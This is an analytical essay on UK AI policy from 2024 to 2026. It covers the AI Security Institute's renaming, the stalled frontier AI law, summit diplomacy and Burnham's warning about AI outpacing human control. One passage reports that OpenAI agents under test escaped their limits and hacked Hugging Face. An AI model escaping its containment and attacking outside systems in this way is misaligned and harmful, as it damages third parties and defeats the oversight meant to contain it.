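In her October 2024 Budget, Reeves raised the rate of employers' National Insurance, a payroll tax, from 13.8 to 15 per cent and lowered the salary at which it starts from £9,100 to £5,000. Mak put the cost at £900 a year for each tech worker, which is about right for somebody earning £33,000. On a salary of £60,000 the increase is more than £1,200, so Mak may have understated the cost to an industry that pays well. But Reeves also raised the allowance that eligible firms can deduct from their bill, from £5,000 to £10,500. With that allowance, a start-up with four employees on £60,000 each would pay slightly less than before.

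Mak told the Commons that tech workers were taking a "wage cut", but wrote in City AM the next day that the £900 was a cost to employers. Employers pay the tax, though they may recover much of it over time through smaller pay rises. In March, Mak gave the example of Luke Shipley, whose start-up had grown from two employees to more than 100 in five years. Shipley had wanted to double his British workforce but was now looking abroad. Kyle replied that Britain had the best environment for technology investment, but did not mention the tax.

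In December, Kit Malthouse, a Conservative on the Commons science committee, had asked Kyle how much of the planned 8.5 per cent rise in DSIT's research budget would go straight back to the Treasury through National Insurance. He estimated that the Francis Crick Institute, a biomedical research centre with 1,500 staff, would owe more than £2 million extra. Kyle said that he had not yet allocated the increase and could not give a figure.

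## Whether Labour kept or weakened the safety work begun at Bletchley

Sunak chaired the session with AI companies at Bletchley. Fifteen months later, Keir Starmer stayed away from the AI Action Summit in Paris, the successor to the Bletchley and Seoul meetings. Mak included Starmer's absence in his list of "eight acts of harm", and it is the only item that concerns the international work the Conservatives had started.

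Peter Kyle went to Paris in Starmer's place. According to LBC's *Refusal to sign AI declaration was ‘based on what’s best’* (2025), another minister, Alex Norris, said Britain's message was the same whoever attended. But a prime minister can bring other leaders to a meeting when a departmental minister usually can't, and Sunak used that power well at Bletchley.

Britain's refusal to sign the closing declaration on 11 February was a sharper break with Bletchley than Starmer's absence. Fifty-seven countries signed it, including China and India, but the United States also refused. In 2023 British diplomats had persuaded both the United States and China to accept the same text. Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking charity Full Fact said the government risked "undercutting its hard-won credibility" on safe AI (LBC, *UK appears not to have signed leaders’ declaration at AI summit*, 2025). Damian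 Collins, a former Conservative technology minister, warned in *What happened at the AI summit in Paris?* that Britain could begin to look irrelevant in a debate between the US and the EU.

Ministers defended the refusal on security grounds. Twycross (2025), a culture minister, wrote to a peer that July that Britain had agreed with much of the declaration and had signed separate agreements in Paris on sustainability and cybersecurity. The government objected that the declaration lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and said too little about national security. On this account, Labour rejected it because it covered too little of what Bletchley had covered. Norris denied that Britain was siding with the new American administration, which reportedly disliked words such as "inclusive" and "sustainable" in the text.

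Mak complained about Starmer's absence, but he is not known to have objected to the refusal to sign. The refusal was the better target, though criticising it would have required him to say whether a Conservative government would have signed.

### From "safety" to "security"

Three days after the summit, at the Munich Security Conference, Kyle renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In the Fortune article *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, Meyer (2025) called this a significant change of approach. Kyle maintained that little had changed. In a written statement to Parliament on 24 February, he said that the new name better reflected "the priorities that [the Institute's staff] have always focused on" (Kyle, 2025).

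The Institute's founding paper of 2023 largely supports Kyle. It listed weapons, cybercrime and loss of human control among the first subjects for testing, and his statement kept them all. He cited Yoshua Bengio's 2025 report on the possibility that risks may come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them, and said that the country could not safely ignore it. Meyer's own examples of the Institute's original purpose are chemical and biological weapons and the loss of control over AI, and Kyle kept both.

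But "always" was an exaggeration, because the founding paper also set out plans to evaluate effects on society, including bias. In a letter to Chi Onwurah, the Labour chair of the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that the Institute would "not focus on issues such as bias or freedom of speech". He left bias to other programmes in his department, such as the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports work on reducing discrimination by AI systems. Neither the letter nor the statement explains what would happen to the founding paper's plans to study manipulation and damage to democracy.

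The new name also suggests a narrower task, because "security" usually implies a hostile person or state. According to *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Rough, 2026), the government had interpreted "AI safety" as preventing and mitigating harm from AI, whether accidental or deliberate.

In other respects Kyle gave the Institute more to do. It gained a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office, and he told it to take a leading role in testing models "wherever they come from, open or closed". An open model is one that anyone can download and run. The testing agreement at Bletchley had covered only companies that attended a session without China, so Kyle's aim, at least as stated, was wider.

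### The law that Labour promised

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". Ritchie quotes this promise in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* and urges the government to keep it. According to GZERO Media's *From Sunak to Starmer*, the new government was expected to announce a bill in the King's Speech in July 2024 but pulled it at the last minute without giving a reason.

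Ministers still stood by the promise in January 2025, when DSIT said in a written parliamentary answer that the new requirements would build on the voluntary commitments made at Bletchley and Seoul and put the Institute on "a permanent footing". These requirements would have largely met the main objection to Sunak's voluntary scheme.

By summer the promise had become much vaguer. When an MP asked in July whether Kyle planned to give the Institute statutory powers, Feryal Clark, the minister for AI, answered for the department. She did not mention the Institute in her reply, and wrote that "most AI systems should be regulated at the point of use" by existing expert regulators (Clark, 2025, *AI Security Institute*). Six days later, Twycross called legislation an "ambition". According to Parallel Parliament, another minister, Kanishka Narayan, gave much the same answer as Clark in April 2026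 when asked about requiring independent safety assessments before companies develop AI with dangerous offensive capabilities.

Regulating AI at the point of use means that, for example, a financial regulator supervises how a bank uses a model, while nobody licenses the model itself. This was essentially the policy of the Conservative white paper. This approach doesn't strictly contradict the manifesto, because "most AI systems" leaves room for special rules for a few developers. But it cannot deal with harm a model does before a customer uses it.

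That problem was no longer hypothetical by the summer of 2026. In July, OpenAI agents undergoing tests escaped their limits and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Onwurah asked Narayan in a Science, Innovation and Technology Committee letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), whether ministers still thought voluntary commitments were enough. She also objected that Matt Clifford, who wrote Labour's Action Plan, had taken a lobbying role at Anthropic while remaining chair of ARIA, a public body that funds research.

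In October, Breese's *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (2026) described the government as struggling to agree how far its rules should go and which risks they should address. The following month, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identified ten gaps in Britain's arrangements. The government had no statutory power to obtain access to models, and the other gaps included mandatory incident reporting, whistleblower protection and a power to stop a developer. Two of the committee's eleven members were Conservatives, but a select committee does not speak for its members' parties, so the report does not establish the Conservative front bench's position.

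More than two years after the election, Labour had not passed the law it promised. Mak was entitled to criticise the delay, as he did in July 2025. But the Conservatives had not legislated either, so Labour had failed to improve the position it inherited on legislation but had not weakened it.

### Labour's complaint about "doomsday scenarios"

In March 2025, Clark complained that the Conservatives had talked too much about "doomsday scenarios". She also credited them with establishing the Institute, according to UKTN, but said they had highlighted only hypothetical outcomes of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match people across most kinds of intellectual work.

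Her criticism fits awkwardly with Kyle's statement of a few weeks earlier, in which he warned of unknown risks from the models. It is also nearly the opposite of what Labour said about Bletchley in 2023. Kyle was already shadow secretary of state, but he did not speak when Michelle Donelan reported to the Commons on the summit, and Matt Rodda replied for Labour. Hansard records that Rodda repeated Sunak's warnings about weapons, terrorism and cyber-attacks and called them "stark warnings" that demanded urgent action. He thought it confusing for the public to hear a prime minister describe such dangers and then say that he was in no rush to regulate. He pointed out that the King's Speech had included a bill on pedicabs in London but not one on frontier AI.

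Rodda also asked how much of the AI Research Resource, to which the Institute was to have priority access, was running. He said that Britain had had less computing power than Finland and Italy earlier that year. Donelan replied that the first of the new facilities would start operating before the end of the year.

By the time Clark spoke, Labour had passed no more legislation on frontier AI than Sunak had. It could have passed more laws to prevent a catastrophe without contradicting its view that ministers should talk about the danger less.

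### How far Mak pressed the point

Mak could easily have asked what was happening to the Institute by putting written questions to ministers, whose departments must reply. He submitted 41 written questions as shadow secretary of state, but none concerned the Institute, the summits, the Seoul commitments or the testing of frontier models. Beyond the Vote's *Written questions by Mak* and Parallel Parliament's *Alan Mak* together reproduce all 41.

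Nineteen of the questions refer to the AI Opportunities Action Plan. In February 2025 Mak asked when Clifford had submitted it, whether officials had edited it, whether ministers had consulted trade unions and how much money they had allocated to it. In July he cited several of its recommendations by number and asked about computing partnerships, skills and a collection of British media for training AI. He did not ask about the plan's recommendation to support the Institute. His closest question to safety, also prompted by the plan, was about the secure use of AI infrastructure and the privacy of its users.

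Four more questions were about a government contract with the British company Faculty AI and whether Kyle had been involved in awarding it. Others were about gene editing, the life sciences, officials' bonuses, and ministers' use of disappearing WhatsApp messages.

Mak is also not known to have reacted to the renaming of the Institute. He may have agreed with it, since a Conservative who disliked burdensome rules had little reason to defend research on bias, and an emphasis on national security suited his party. But by not responding, he never tested the most obvious evidence for a charge that Labour was neglecting safety. He could have asked whether the Institute's budget had fallen, how many models it had tested before release, or which companies had refused it access.

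### The Institute after DSIT

In July 2026 the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, abolished DSIT, the department Mak had said the Conservatives were proud to have created. According to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*, the Cabinet Office took the Institute and AI strategy, an enlarged business department took science, and the culture department took online safety and telecoms. Burnham also set up an AI taskforce at the centre of government. The Institute for Government, a think tank, called the abolition "a mistake", arguing that splitting the work between three departments with wider briefs would make it harder to coordinate.

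The move may have helped the Institute by bringing it closer to the prime minister. It already had a direct link to Downing Street under Starmer, whose AI adviser, Jade Leung, was also the Institute's chief technology officer. According to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), Leung's main worry was that the technology was moving much faster than the governments that had to respond to it.

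Parliament has found the Institute harder to reach. Liam Byrne, the Labour chair of the business committee, complained in a letter to the Institute's director, Henry de Zoete, that the committee's July request for a meeting had gone unconfirmed for almost two months. He added that the date eventually offered fell in a recess, when members were unavailable (Byrne, 2026, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*).

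The Institute still depends on companies for access to their models. AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* relays a September 2026 Financial Times report that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the Institute. Ed Davey, the Liberal Democrat leader, raised the matter with Burnham in the Commons. Similar reports had appeared under Sunak in April 2024, so Labour inherited this weakness, but it has not corrected it.

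### Burnham's warning of 30 November

On 30 November 2026 Burnham told the Liaison Committee, made up of Commons committee chairs, that AI companies might be nearing the point where AI could improve itself with little or no human involvement. The Institute had written to him the day before. In a transcript published by Byrne, *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026), the prime minister reads out the Institute's conclusion that capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", though it remained "highly uncertain". *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the letter also said current safety methods had "significant limitations" and that there was no reliable proof they would work on more powerful systems.

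This was much the same danger that Sunak had described before Bletchley, though Sunak had treated it as remote. Twenty months after Clark's interview, a Labour prime minister was giving a graver warning than the one his party had criticised. Burnham also credited Sunak with setting up the Institute, which he called "a global asset".

His response also resembled Sunak's. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), Burnham wants the G20, the group of large economies that Britain will chair in 2027, to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI built on four principles:

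- people can tell when an AI system is going wrong and step in
- developers are open about the risks and quick to report incidents
- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors

Burnham suggested to the committee that the independent experts might work inside the companies' laboratories, which would go well beyond what the companies accepted at Bletchley. For now he has asked the companies to be transparent and offered them the Institute's help in evaluating their models. He has also offered the Institute's expertise to other countries, and the Institute is to publish proposals for international standards before the G20 meets in Miami.

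The Budget also provided £500 million in new money for testing frontier AI, for cyber defences that use AI, and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils, on top of £200 million in the last Spending Review. The announcement gives no figure for the Institute's share, so it doesn't show whether Labour is spending more on testing than the Conservatives had planned. The one bill that Burnham promised to pass, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, strengthens the defences of essential services and requires them to report serious attacks within 24 hours. It helps protect the targets of AI-assisted attacks but doesn't include the rules that the manifesto promised for companies that build the models.
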